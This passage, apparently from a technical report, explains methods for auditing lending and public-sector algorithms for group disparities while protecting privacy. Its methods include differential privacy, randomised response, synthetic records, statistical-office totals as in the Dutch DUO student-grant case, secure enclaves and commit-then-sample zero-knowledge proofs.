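Suppose an observer knows everything about the lender's applicants except one person's group. Whatever the lender publishes, the observer's odds that this person belongs to B can rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0.05 the factor is about 1.05, so the observer learns almost nothing. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a comparison of fairness methods on private data, describes ε values such as 10 or 20 as weaker guarantees. At ε = 10, the odds can change by a factor of up to about 22,000.

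Later calculations on the published result cannot weaken the guarantee, but the values of ε from separate releases add up. A lender that published its approval rates every quarter with ε = 0.5 would reach a total of ε = 2 in a year, and the factor would rise from 1.6 to 7.4. A claim that data are "protected by differential privacy" therefore means little unless the provider states ε and the number of releases. In 2025 NIST, the American standards institute, finalised guidelines for evaluating such claims because a lack of standards had made differential privacy harder to use well.

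### Noise that each person adds

Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, protects people who don't trust whoever is asking. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) describes a version that uses coin tosses. Each applicant tosses a coin in secret and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they toss again and report B for heads or A for tails. They report their true group with probability 3/4. A member of B is three times as likely to report B as a member of A is, so e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1.

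Suppose the lender's 10,000 applicants all do this, with 9,500 in group A and 500 in group B. About 375 members of B report B, but so do about 2,375 members of A. Only 14% of the 2,750 people who report B are members, so each of them can plausibly deny belonging to B.

The approval rate is 62.0% among those who report B and 63.7% among those who report A. The raw gap is only 1.8 percentage points, although the true gap is 15. The auditor can correct for this because it knows how the coins behave:

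true share of B = 2 × reported share of B − ½

Among all applicants, 27.5% report B, which gives a true share of 5%, or 500 people, after correcting for the noise. Among the 6,325 approved applicants, about 26.9% report B, which gives 245 people after the same correction. B's approval rate is therefore 245 out of 500, or 49%, and the corrected gap is 15 points.

Those figures assume that the coins land exactly as expected. In practice, chance gives the estimated gap a 95% margin of error of about 18 points, compared with 4.5 if everyone had answered truthfully. The gap could be anywhere from 3 points in B's favour to 33 in A's, which is too wide a range to certify anything. The lender would need about 170,000 applicants to reduce the margin to 4.5 points. Much of the problem is that group B is so small. With only 2,000 applicants, split equally between the groups, the margin would be about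 9 points.

LinkedIn uses randomised response with far less noise. Before the encrypted tests described earlier, it randomly changes 5.26% of the races that members have reported. Osoba and colleagues give ε as 4.5 and accept that this is high for a standalone guarantee. They rely on encryption and prompt deletion for most of the protection. Because LinkedIn adds the noise after members have answered, the noise does not hide their answers from the company, but it does make people harder to identify by comparing repeated tests.

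### Noise that a trusted holder adds to totals

If one organisation holds everyone's true group, it can count first and add noise afterwards. Calculating the lender's approval gap requires four totals: the approvals and rejections in each group. Changing one person's group changes two of these totals by one each. The organisation can therefore achieve ε-differential privacy by adding noise to each total from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2 ÷ ε. This distribution makes small errors common and large ones rare. At ε = ln 3, the noise typically moves each total by about two people.

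The table compares the two methods for the lender's 10,000 applicants. The margins include ordinary sampling error.

| ε | Most that the odds can change | Margin if each applicant adds noise | Margin if the holder adds noise to totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 90 times | 5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1.1 | 3 times | 18 points | 4.5 points |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | About 40 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.05 | 1.05 times | No usable estimate | 16 points |

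The holder does much better because it adds noise only four times, whereas all 10,000 survey answers are noisy. In the survey, the noise in the 9,500 answers from group A obscures the 500 from group B. Noisy totals also improve faster as the data grows. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) shows that with four times as many people, sampling error halves but the error from noise falls to a quarter.

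The same holds for ratios such as the four-fifths ratio. Their earlier paper, *Differentially private ratio statistics* (Shoham and Ligett, 2025), found that a ratio of two noisy counts was very likely to be within 0.1 of the true value when both counts were at least 50 and ε was above 1. That accuracy is enough for many purposes, but not for a lender whose ratio of 0.77 is only 0.03 below the threshold. Larger counts would reduce the error.

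### How much noise an audit can tolerate

In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested noisy totals in simulated audits. They trained one model to predict whether people on parole in Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict whether low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They set aside 7,750 records to audit the first model and 66,525 to audit the second. They added noise to each racial group's totals at values of ε from 0.01 to 10, and repeated the process on 100 random splits of the data. They also created versions with large disparities by assigning most people who received a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group.

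They found the estimates reliable at about ε = 0.5 with 1,000 records, and at about ε = 0.05 with more than 5,000. By "reliable" they mean that an auditor would be very unlikely to misread the result, for example by missing a disparity or attributing it to the wrong group. The estimated size of the gap could still be far off. With 1,000 records and ε = 0.5, only 8% of the estimates for the high-disparity insurance model fell inside the 95% interval from the full audit set, compared with 41% for the parole model. The shortage of records explains much of this, since even without noise, only half of the estimates from about 1,550 parole records fell inside the interval.

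These thresholds are therefore useful for detecting a disparity but not for deciding whether it exceeds a limit. They also depend on the size of the smaller group, which made up 21% of the insurance data and 43% of the parole data. If the lender had 1,000 applicants, 50 would belong to group B. The margin would then be 14 points without added noise and 21 points with the holder's noise at ε = 0.5.

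Totals alone can serve as legal evidence. Zaccour and colleagues describe a 2021 Dutch investigation of an algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud. The investigation relied entirely on totals and later served as evidence of indirect discrimination. They think noisy totals would suit routine public reporting if organisations disclose ε and the sample size. But an auditor with only totals cannot investigate why a gap exists, so they still want auditors to have access to individual records.

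### Synthetic records

A provider can instead release synthetic records, which describe invented people but imitate the patterns in the real data. An auditor can analyse these records like ordinary ones. Synthetic records can still reproduce details of real people, but some generators add enough noise to satisfy differential privacy.

Zaccour and colleagues tested four synthetic data generators and advise against using any of them for fairness audits. In the records from PrivBayes, a differentially private generator, the groups appeared equal whether the real disparity was large or small. The records from the other three partly reflected the difference between large and small disparities but still understated every disparity.

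Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, are more optimistic. They note that an auditor who queries a model from outside doesn't know what the provider's real applicants are like. They trained a model on Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and its gap between men and women was 1 percentage point. Auditors who tested it on people from another state would have misjudged that gap by about 13 points on average.

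In P2NIA, the provider supplies the missing information in a single release:

1. The auditor tells the lender which protected attribute to include and how many records it wants.
2. The lender runs its model on its own data and records each decision alongside the applicant's details and true outcome.
3. It either randomises those records or trains a generator on them.
4. It produces the requested number of private records.
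5. It sends them to the auditor.
6. The auditor calculates the approval gap or another fairness measure from them.

The lender doesn't have to keep its model open to queries, and the auditor can analyse the records repeatedly without using up more privacy.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested randomised response and two synthetic data generators, MST and AIM. Both generators count how often combinations of a few attributes occur, add noise to the counts, and create records that fit the noisy counts. On two sets of census data, all three methods estimated the approval gap more accurately than an outside audit did, even with modest samples. The generators also greatly reduced the error for equal opportunity and equalised odds.

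The comparison favored P2NIA because the outside auditor made up applicants by picking each attribute at random from its possible values. Most of the results use ε = 10. That setting may still make practical attacks harder, but its formal guarantee allows an observer's odds to change 22,000-fold. The estimates became less accurate at small values of ε, and on one dataset the two generators were unstable at intermediate values.

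P2NIA probably did better than the generators in Zaccour and colleagues' tests because its designers set MST and AIM to preserve chosen patterns, including every combination of group, true outcome and decision, plus 12 randomly chosen pairs of attributes. Other patterns may disappear. For example, the unequal treatment in the model described earlier appears only when the auditor divides applicants by both group and sex. A generator that preserved approval rates by group and by sex, but not by both together, would hide it. An auditor who knows in advance which measure they want can get it more directly from noisy totals. Synthetic records are most attractive for questions nobody planned, but the answers to those questions are the least likely to be correct.

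### When the provider adds the noise

Differential privacy limits what the auditor can learn about individual applicants, but it doesn't stop the provider from misleading the auditor. In P2NIA, the lender under review chooses the records, runs the model, adds the noise and releases the result. False group labels can go unnoticed, as they can with a zero-knowledge proof about sealed records. The auditor can't check synthetic records with applicants, because those records don't describe real people. Zaccour and colleagues call for legal requirements on data integrity for this reason.

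A lender with genuine records can also cheat by choosing the noise. At ε = 0.05, the noise in the four totals typically moves the measured gap by about 8 points. If the lender drew the noise ten times and published the most flattering result, its 15-point gap would typically appear to be about 3 points. An auditor that knew ε could tell that the margin of error was wide, but not that the lender had chosen among several draws. The lender could rule this out by sealing its records, letting the auditor contribute to the random numbers that generate the noise, and giving a zero-knowledge proof that the published totals combine the sealed records with that noise.

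With randomised response at the source, the regulator doesn't have to rely on the provider for the group labels, but applicants have to follow the coin tosses. Some members of B may report A whatever the coins show. If 100 of the 500 did so, the correction formula would count only 350 members of B. The estimated gap would also be wrong if the applicants who ignored the coins had a different approval rate from the rest.

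### Whether noise hides harm to small groups

Critics object that noise distorts the figures most for small minorities, who may most need an audit. *Equity and Privacy* (2021) argues that this is unavoidable, since noise strong enough to hide individuals can also hide what is distinctive about a small group. In the lender's totals, noise at ε = 0.5 widens the margin of error from 4.5 to 4.8 points for 500 people, from 11 to 14 points for a subgroup of 83, and from 22 to about 45 points for a group of 20.

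Shoham and Ligett reply that noise matters most where there was already too little data to support a conclusion. In an aspirin trial with about 22,000 people, noise at ε = 0.5 made the interval for the ratio of heart attack rates only 13% wider. In a tuberculosis trial with 107 patients, the average width of the interval for the ratio of survival rates rose from 0.46 to 141, because the noise occasionally pushed a small count close to zero. Shoham and Ligett point out that ratios from such small tables are fragile even without noise.

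This reply works for a certificate that covers future applicants, but not for one that covers only past decisions, because those involve no sampling error. For a group of 20, noise at ε = 0.5 would add a margin of error of about 39 points to a figure the auditor would otherwise know exactly.

Small groups also have more to lose from weak privacy, so removing the noise would expose the people the audit is supposed to help. *A Roadmap for Greater Public Use of Privacy-Sensitive Government Data* (2022) accepts that noise makes figures for small populations less accurate in percentage terms, but adds that the risk of re-identification falls disproportionately on disadvantaged groups, including racial minorities.

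Better design can reduce the conflict. *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2022) studied the US Census Bureau's privacy system using premature deaths in Massachusetts. Early versions of the system caused larger errors in death rates for Black people than for white people, but newer versions reduced the problem. *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023) found that generating synthetic data separately for each group narrowed accuracy gaps between groups, with little loss overall.

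A regulator with the legal power to see exact totals can more simply base its decision on those totals and add noise only to the version it publishes. The public would then have to trust the regulator's account of what happened to the smallest groups.

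## Trusted third parties and secure hardware

Counting approvals by group exactly requires access to both the decisions and the group labels. An outside organisation could hold the labels and do the counting, or a sealed part of a processor could do it without letting the machine's owner see the data. Both options avoid most of the cryptography described earlier, but applicants and providers have to trust an institution or a chip maker.

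### A third party that holds the labels

*Fairer machine learning in the real world* (Veale and Binns, 2017) makes three proposals for organisations that lack data on ethnicity, sexuality or disability for legal, institutional or commercial reasons. Privacy International summarises them in *Three approaches to mitigating hidden bias in machine learning*. In the first, a trusted third party stores the sensitive data, uses it to check models for discrimination, and can help build fairness constraints into them. In the second, organisations share what they know about bias on an online platform. The third is to search for suspicious patterns without using protected attributes.

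Under the first proposal, the example lender would send its decisions to the third party, which would return only each group's approval rate. The lender would not learn anyone's group, but the third party would learn which applicants the lender had refused.

Kilbertus and colleagues object that people must trust whoever holds their protected attributes. This objection is weaker if the holder is a national statistical office, which may already have the information. If so, the office would learn only the lender's decisions from the check, whereas a new body would have to ask people for their ethnicity. They also object that the provider must disclose its model. Sending only the decisions avoids this, but the third party then cannot test how the model would treat other applicants.

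### The Dutch student grant checks

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it looked for fraud by giving each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Staff then went through the list and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit. The score did not use ethnicity or nationality.

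In June 2023 lawyers told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, a foundation that DUO hired to investigate. That was alarming but weak evidence, since students who get a lawyer may differ from the rest. The education ministry then had the consulting firm PwC examine the checks, but PwC had migration statistics only by postcode. PwC found it plausible that DUO had checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than their risk scores justified. The government apologised for indirect discrimination on March 1, 2024.

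DUO also asked Statistics Netherlands (CBS) for help, because CBS has records of where residents and their parents were born. The education ministry's letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2024), describes how CBS linked these records to DUO's list of grant recipients and to the results of each stage of the checks. On May 6, CBS gave DUO and Algorithm Audit totals for 1,401 groups of students, covering more than 300,000 people. It rounded the totals to the nearest ten and withheld the smallest groups. Neither DUO nor Algorithm Audit received any individual student's origin.

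The table gives the 2014 results from Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). "Non-European background" means that the student or a parent was born outside Europe.

| Students in 2014 | Number | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Had a high-risk score | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Checked, no misuse found | 1,570 | 45.5% |
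| Checked, misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to have a high-risk score, and 6.2 times as likely to face a check. They were three times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse. DUO found more misuse where it looked more, so the last row does not show that they misused the grant more often. DUO had also checked a random sample of students, but it was too small to show whether they did.

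DUO selected about 3.2% of students with a non-European background for checks, and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. The four-fifths rule would have missed this disparity. If not being checked counts as the favourable decision, the ratio is 96.8 ÷ 99.5, or 0.97, well above the rule's 0.8 threshold. For rare and harmful decisions, a certificate should compare how often each group suffers the harm.

A certificate for the scoring model alone would also have missed most of the problem. Among students with high-risk scores, staff selected those with a non-European background 5.5 times as often as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that prejudice by individual officials was responsible. Staff instructions, such as one not to visit student houses, may have contributed, but Algorithm Audit did not investigate the cause.

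A single ratio can mislead. In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to have a high-risk score. But DUO put students in a separate category if it did not know their parents' address, and many of these students had been born outside Europe. Without that category, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that 48% of students with a non-European background had high-risk scores, compared with 34% of everyone else. Staff selected students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as students of Dutch origin.

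### What followed

The CBS figures came after the apology, so they mainly added evidence of how large the disparity was and where it arose. The Ministerie van OCW told parliament on May 22, 2024 that the bias seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested, although the two methods were not directly comparable.

That October, a court threw out the evidence against one student because DUO had obtained it through a discriminatory selection process. In a letter dated November 11, the Dutch education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand from these checks between 2012 and June 2023. It expected this to affect about 10,000 students and cost €47 million, plus about €14 million in administration. According to the technology magazine Computable, the Dutch data protection authority also found DUO's use of the algorithm discriminatory and therefore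 unlawful.

DUO began the repayments in September 2025. In April 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Education, Culture and Science accepted that the state was also liable for damages. It plans to offer €500 to students who had a visit but no penalty, and €2,000 plus interest to those it penalised. It expects this to cost about €80 million, half of it for administration, and to finish in 2030.

### Why few companies could do the same

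A statistical office can do this work because it already holds the data, knows how to link records, and has a secure place to do so. But its legal mandate limits whom it can help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) explains that Dutch public bodies can occasionally obtain such totals, but private organisations cannot request them. A Dutch version of the example lender would therefore need a change in the law to get the check.

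According to its 2022 annual report, CBS releases all its statistics to everyone at the same time, whoever pays for them. It published the DUO tables on May 21, 2024. A lender might not want to volunteer for a similar check, because it would have to accept publication of its results whether it passed or failed.

Linking records can also introduce errors. If the office matches an applicant to the wrong person, it may assign the wrong group label, with the same effects as an error in estimated race. The office also depends on the list it receives. Algorithm Audit notes that the data went through quality checks but does not guarantee that DUO's and CBS's data were free of errors. It gives the total number of students selected in 2014 as 2,810, but its figures by risk category add up to 3,180, a difference too large to be due to rounding. The share with a non-European background is about 63%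 either way, so the discrepancy does not change that finding, but someone with only the totals cannot trace the other 370 students.

Rounding barely affects the results for large groups, but it can make them useless for small ones. If a table shows 20 applicants and 10 approvals, the true numbers could be 24 and 11 or 15 and 14, so the approval rate could be anywhere from 46% to 93%.

A statistics office's categories may not match the protected attribute. Statistics Netherlands (CBS), for example, records where people and their parents were born, so it counts the grandchildren of migrants as Dutch. If a model discriminated against these grandchildren because of their ethnicity, the measured disparity would be too small.

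An auditor must also decide in advance which totals to request. Holstege and colleagues faced this problem when they tested a version of Veale and Binns's third proposal on the DUO data. Without using origin, their program sorted students with similar characteristics into clusters and looked for differences in risk scores. In one cluster, half the students had high-risk scores, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The researchers had no CBS totals for the clusters themselves, so they used the totals for each combination of education, age and distance to estimate that 41% of the first cluster had a non-European background, compared with 17% and 10% of the others. The method can help an auditor find a suspicious pattern, but the auditor needs outside data to connect it to a protected group.

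Delay is a further problem for certification. The CBS totals arrived almost a year after the journalists' reports, and the main results covered checks from 2014 and 2019. That was acceptable for an investigation of past conduct, but a lender that retrains its model every year would receive a certificate for a model it no longer used, unless the statistics office routinely produced such totals.

### How secure hardware runs an audit

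Secure hardware replaces the trusted institution with an isolated area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The hardware can also sign a report of which software is running inside, using a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. Checking this report is called remote attestation.

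Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a procedure that would work as follows for the example lender:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on an audit program and an audit set with group labels.
2. The sealed area starts up and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a report that links the key to a hash, or fingerprint, of the software running there.
3. The lender and the auditor check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the software they expect.
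4. The lender encrypts its model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the program and the audit set.
5. The program runs the model and releases only the overall result, such as the two approval rates.
6. The hardware signs a second report that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, program and audit set. The sealed area publishes this report in a public log.

The auditor never sees the model, and the lender cannot tune the model to the audit records because it never sees them. But the lender has to accept a program it cannot read. A malicious program could leak parts of the model through its result, which is one reason to release only a single overall result and to have the regulator inspect the program.

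The signed report shows which program ran, not whether the program was correct or the group labels were true. A lender that supplied its own labels could falsify them, as it could before generating a zero-knowledge proof.

### What it costs

*Verifiable Fairness* (2023) cites a 2022 paper by Saerom Park, Seongmin Kim and Yeon-sup Lim, who designed a fairness audit that runs on Intel's SGX secure hardware. They also studied what happens if someone corrupts the data before the audit. SGX belongs to an early generation of secure hardware, whose limited memory made machine learning difficult. Newer designs can isolate a whole virtual machine, which leaves room for larger models.

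Schnabl and colleagues tested their procedure on Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's Nitro hardware. They measured its general knowledge, its summaries and how often it produced toxic text. They did not measure fairness between groups, but a fairness audit would run the model in the same way. The table gives the cost of processing tokens, the short pieces of text that language models handle.

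| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, sealed area | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, no sealed area | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no sealed area | $0.12 | 202 |

The sealed audit cost about 48 times as much as running the model normally. Using an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor multiplied the cost by 21.7, and sealing the computation roughly doubled it again because it required a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with sealed areas to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, but they left that test for future work.

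Even the higher cost is affordable for many audits. Auditing a hiring model that processes 1,000 tokens for each of 2,000 applicants would cost about $116, though it would take nearly two weeks on one machine. The cost would be negligible for the example lender's small scoring model. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models are far slower.

Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model by storing its parameters less precisely. The compressed version answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The hardware can certify that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two are equally fair. A provider that uses the full model should therefore have that model audited, or show separately that compression does not change the approval gap.

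### Whom each method trusts

| Method | Whom people must trust | What could happen if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check by a statistical office | The office | It leaks the decisions or group labels, or reports false totals. |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | A flaw exposes the model and labels, or lets someone forge a report. |
| Secure multi-party computation (MPC) | Two organisations not to pool their secret shares | Together they can read every applicant's answer. |
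| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider, which usually holds the labels | It misuses the labels, or proves a true statement about false records. |

A statistical office is a single point of failure, but it has legal duties of confidentiality and a reputation to protect. It also has no commercial stake in the result, unlike Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid. However, outsiders usually have to trust the office's totals because they cannot see the records behind them.

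Anyone can check the signature on a report from secure hardware, but trusting the report also means trusting a chip that hardly anyone can check. Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in such hardware. Some leak protected data through side effects of the computation, and others let an attacker interfere with the computation. Makers can often fix these flaws, and the signed report identifies the firmware, so an auditor can reject a version with a known problem. If someone discovers a flaw after the report is signed, the regulator may have to repeat the audit, which is impossible if the lender has already deleted the group labels.

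The chip maker and the owner of the machine may be the same company. In Schnabl and colleagues' test, Amazon supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud service, so the signed report offered little protection against Amazon.

MPC does not depend on a chip maker, but the trust it requires depends on who runs the computation. With *PrivFair* (2022), a software library for fairness audits, the provider and the auditor can run the computation themselves, so neither has to hand its data to anyone else. They can also have outside servers run it, but must then trust those servers not to pool what they receive.

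Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the maker it trusts. But every chip then holds the secret data, so one faulty chip is enough to leak it. With MPC, by contrast, requiring a third organisation's share makes a leak less likely.

The methods can also be combined. A statistical office could send encrypted group labels to a sealed area, and the lender could send its encrypted decisions there. The office would not learn whom the lender had refused, and the lender would not learn anyone's group. They would still need a way to match their records, and the program in the sealed area would have to withhold results for very small groups.

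In Europe, the location of the machine matters too. If a lender that holds ethnicity data runs the sealed area on its own premises, the data never leaves the company, which fits the AI Act's ban on passing it to other parties. But the lender then has physical access to the machine used to check its model, and a reason to tamper with it. An independent data centre would reduce that risk, but the lender would have to send the data outside the company, and it is unclear whether encryption makes that lawful.

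## Tying the certificate to the model in use

Whichever method an auditor uses, the result describes one model tested on one set of records on one day, but regulators and applicants care about the decisions the lender makes afterwards. Applying the certificate to those decisions requires three inferences, each with its own condition.

| Inference | Condition |
|---|---|
| From the audit set to future applicants | The audit set is a large enough random sample of the people who will apply, and the lender fixed its model before seeing it. |
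| From the model checked to the model used | The lender's real decisions come from the model it submitted, with the same cutoff score. |
| From the day of the check to later days | Neither the model nor the applicants have changed enough to push the gap past the limit. |

### Commit, sample, prove

A proof about a dataset that the provider knew in advance need not hold for new applicants. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, propose a repair that mainly changes the order of events:

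1. The lender commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random sample and sends it to the lender.
3. The lender gives a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed model meets the standard on that sample.

The lender cannot tailor its model to records it has not seen. The main remaining risk is that the sample is unrepresentative by chance, which the auditor can make less likely by drawing more records.

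Luck and colleagues bound the chance of a wrong verdict when the audit tests accuracy. Suppose the regulator's limit on the model's error rate is t, and the auditor accepts the model if its error rate on a sample of n records is at most t + δ, where the tolerance δ allows for chance. The chance of failing a model that meets the limit is then at most 2e^(−2nδ²), and so is the chance of passing one whose true error rate is above t + 2δ. Both are below 0.001 with 10,000 records and a tolerance of 0.02, or with 40,000 records and a tolerance of 0.01.

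Estimating the approval gap takes more data because it compares two estimated rates. The auditor accepts a measured gap of up to t + 2δ, and a pass guarantees a true gap of at most t + 4δ. The probability of each kind of error is at most 4e^(−2nδ²), where n is now the number of people from the smaller group. For a tolerance δ of 2 percentage points and error rates of 0.001, the auditor needs about 10,400 people from each group.

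If the limit were 10 points, that certificate would guarantee only that the gap was no more than 18. The example lender's 15-point gap is between the two, so neither a pass nor a failure is guaranteed. In practice the lender would fail about 93% of the time, because the auditor rejects any measured gap above 14 points. Guaranteeing a failure would take about 27,000 people from each group.

These bounds are cautious. The usual normal approximation requires about 3,000 people per group instead of 10,400. Either way, finding the people is harder than producing the proof, which takes little computation for a small model.

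Luck and colleagues also reviewed nine earlier certification systems. Most either didn't state when the provider sees the audit set or assumed that the provider was honest about its model or training data. Several could adopt the new order of steps with little change. Confidential-PROFITT would be harder to adapt because it also checks each question in a decision tree, and someone would have to show that those checks hold for new applicants. FairProof avoids the problem by certifying each applicant's decision separately, but it provides no evidence before the model goes into use.

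### Fewer evaluations, but not fewer people

An auditor can have the provider do much of the work without having to trust the provider. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, consider an auditor who must tell acceptable rates from unacceptable ones that differ by a margin g. Alone, the auditor would have to run the model on a number of records proportional to 1/g². With the provider's help, that number is proportional to only 1/g.

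In the simplest version, the provider reports the model's result for every record in the sample and the auditor rechecks some at random. To shift a rate by 2 percentage points, the provider must misreport at least 2% of the records. An auditor who rechecks 150 records has a 95% chance of finding at least one false result.

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor still needs on the order of 1/g² fresh samples, where g is the margin, unless the rate is close to 0% or 100%. This holds however many messages the auditor exchanges with the provider. The provider can run the model for the auditor, but the auditor can't rely on the provider's description of the applicants. Halving the margin therefore doubles the amount of rechecking and quadruples the number of people the auditor must sample.

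This help is of little use to the example lender, because running the scoring model takes almost no effort. It would be more useful for a hiring model whose answers people have to read and judge.

It could also help where the provider already holds group labels, as many employers do, because the auditor's rechecks can include looking up someone's group. The auditor could draw thousands of fresh applicants, use the employer's labels for most of them and contact a few hundred to confirm their group. The labels would have to be nearly right, because Couteau and colleagues show that when the two sides may honestly disagree about some records, their method works only if the margin is more than twice the average disagreement. If the provider had estimated the labels and got 5% wrong, the margin would have to exceed 10 percentage points.

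Synthetic applicants would also reduce the amount of sampling needed. If both sides use the same public program to generate them, the auditor needs to generate only about 1/g records. A lottery result drawn after the lender seals its model could determine which applicants the program produces, so neither side could choose convenient ones. Many auditors could then reuse the same set of applicants.

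A certificate based on synthetic applicants would describe an invented population. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most τ between the real and synthetic populations, and a group makes up a share β of the synthetic one. The group's approval rate could then be wrong by as much as 2τ ÷ (β − τ). If the group makes up 5% of synthetic applicants and τ is one percentage point, the error could be as large as 50 percentage points. Synthetic applicants are therefore a poor basis for certifying how a model treats a small minority.

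### Checking that the model shown is the model used

Sealing a model is useful only if someone checks real decisions against the seal. Luck and colleagues describe a version in which the lender gives every applicant a proof that the decision came from the certified model. Checking only disputed decisions, or a random sample of all decisions as in OATH, takes less computation.

The seal must cover everything that determines the outcome, including the cutoff, but it does not cover the decisions of staff who can override the model. In the Dutch student grant checks, staff choices added a large disparity to the one in the risk scores.

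Many auditors have no sealed model and can only submit test applications, so the provider can give them fairer answers than it gives customers. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, note that regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance. They also mention a study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm by Meta and outside scientists, which drew criticism over differences in the algorithm's behaviour before and during the study.

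One proposal is for the auditor to use test cases whose correct answers it already knows. The auditor checks whether the fairness gap is small and whether the answers contain no more errors than those of a model whose answers had not been altered. A provider that alters its answers to look fair will often make more errors.

Suppose the example lender's auditor tests 1,000 people from each group. To close its 15-point gap, the lender must change 150 refusals in group B to approvals, which is 7.5% of all answers. If 15% of the unaltered answers are wrong and every change adds an error, the error rate rises to 22.5% and the auditor will probably notice. But if the lender changes only borderline cases and half of the changes are correct, the error rate stays at 15%.

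Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the idea on census employment data and photographs of celebrities. Manipulation could typically reduce the measured gap by 10 to 20 points. With up to 5,000 test cases, the auditor could prevent nearly all hidden unfairness when the task was recognising whether a celebrity was smiling, which models do well. Some unfairness remained undetectable on the other tasks.

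The auditor must also keep its test cases secret, because a provider that knows them can always find answers that look both fair and plausible. The method fails completely if the correct answers show no gap between the groups, because a provider can then look fair by giving correct answers. For loans, the correct answer is also unknown for anyone the lender rejects. Prior knowledge is a useful extra check for an auditor limited to test applications, but it is weaker than a sealed model.

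### Where fresh group labels could come from

Luck and colleagues propose a repair in which the auditor draws fresh records with group labels attached, but the regulator cannot draw such records. The auditor also sends the labelled records to the lender, which would then learn each person's group. The auditor could withhold the labels and count the approvals itself, but it would then see thousands of individual decisions, which would make the model easier to copy.

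The table shows three ways to get the labels, assuming group B makes up 5% of applicants and the auditor needs 10,400 people from each group.

| Source of labels | People needed | Main cost | Main threat to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' encrypted answers | 208,000 who answer | About $1 million, if each receives $5 | People who answer may differ from those who don't |
| A statistical office | 208,000 applicants matched to its records | Legal authority and secure matching | Wrong matches and unsuitable categories |
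| Recruited volunteers | 20,800 | Recruitment and complete financial records, for every audit | Volunteers may not resemble applicants |

After the lender seals its model, each new applicant could state their group in encrypted form through secure multi-party computation (MPC). The lender could not have tuned the model to these applicants' records, because it sealed the model before they applied. It would also have to prove that its decisions came from the sealed model.

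The lender and the regulator have to ask everyone, since they don't know who belongs to B. In He and colleagues' survey, 80% accepted a $5 check, though real participation might be lower. If 80% answered, a lender with 10,000 applicants a year would collect 400 answers from group B each year and need 26 years to reach 10,400. Even the less cautious figure of 3,000 would take more than seven years. A bank with a million applicants a year could reach 10,400 in just over three months.

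A statistical office could match everyone who applied after the lender sealed its model to its own records, which would avoid both payments and missing answers, though the law remains the main obstacle. The office could not draw the sample from its own files, because it usually lacks the credit histories that the model needs. The lender would have to send every application or let a public lottery choose them, since it could otherwise leave out unfavorable ones.

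The office cannot create more applicants from group B either. For a small lender, the office could calculate last year's gap without sampling error but could say much less about next year's.

An auditor can recruit equal numbers of volunteers from each group, so it needs only a tenth as many people. But the volunteers must hand over all the information the model uses, and they may live in different places from real applicants. Suppose 70% of group A's volunteers and 50% of group B's come from district X, compared with 80% of group A's applicants and 30% of group B's. The lender's gap between the groups would appear to be 6 points instead of 15.

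Once the lender has seen the volunteers' records, the auditor needs new volunteers for the next audit. MPC or secure hardware could hide the records from the lender so that the auditor could reuse them, although each published result would still reveal a little about the records.

Collecting encrypted answers with each application looks like the best option for a large lender. Small lenders that buy the same model could pool their applicants, but the certificate would then describe the combined population and could hide a large gap at one lender.

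### How an unchanged model drifts

The gap can change when the applicants change, even if the lender keeps the same model. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that this can happen when the outcome becomes more or less common in one group.

Suppose 70% of the applicants in each group would repay, and the model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It approves 62% of each group, so there is no gap. If a recession reduces group B's repayment rate to 45%, the model approves only 47% of B. The gap is then 15 points and the four-fifths ratio is 0.76.

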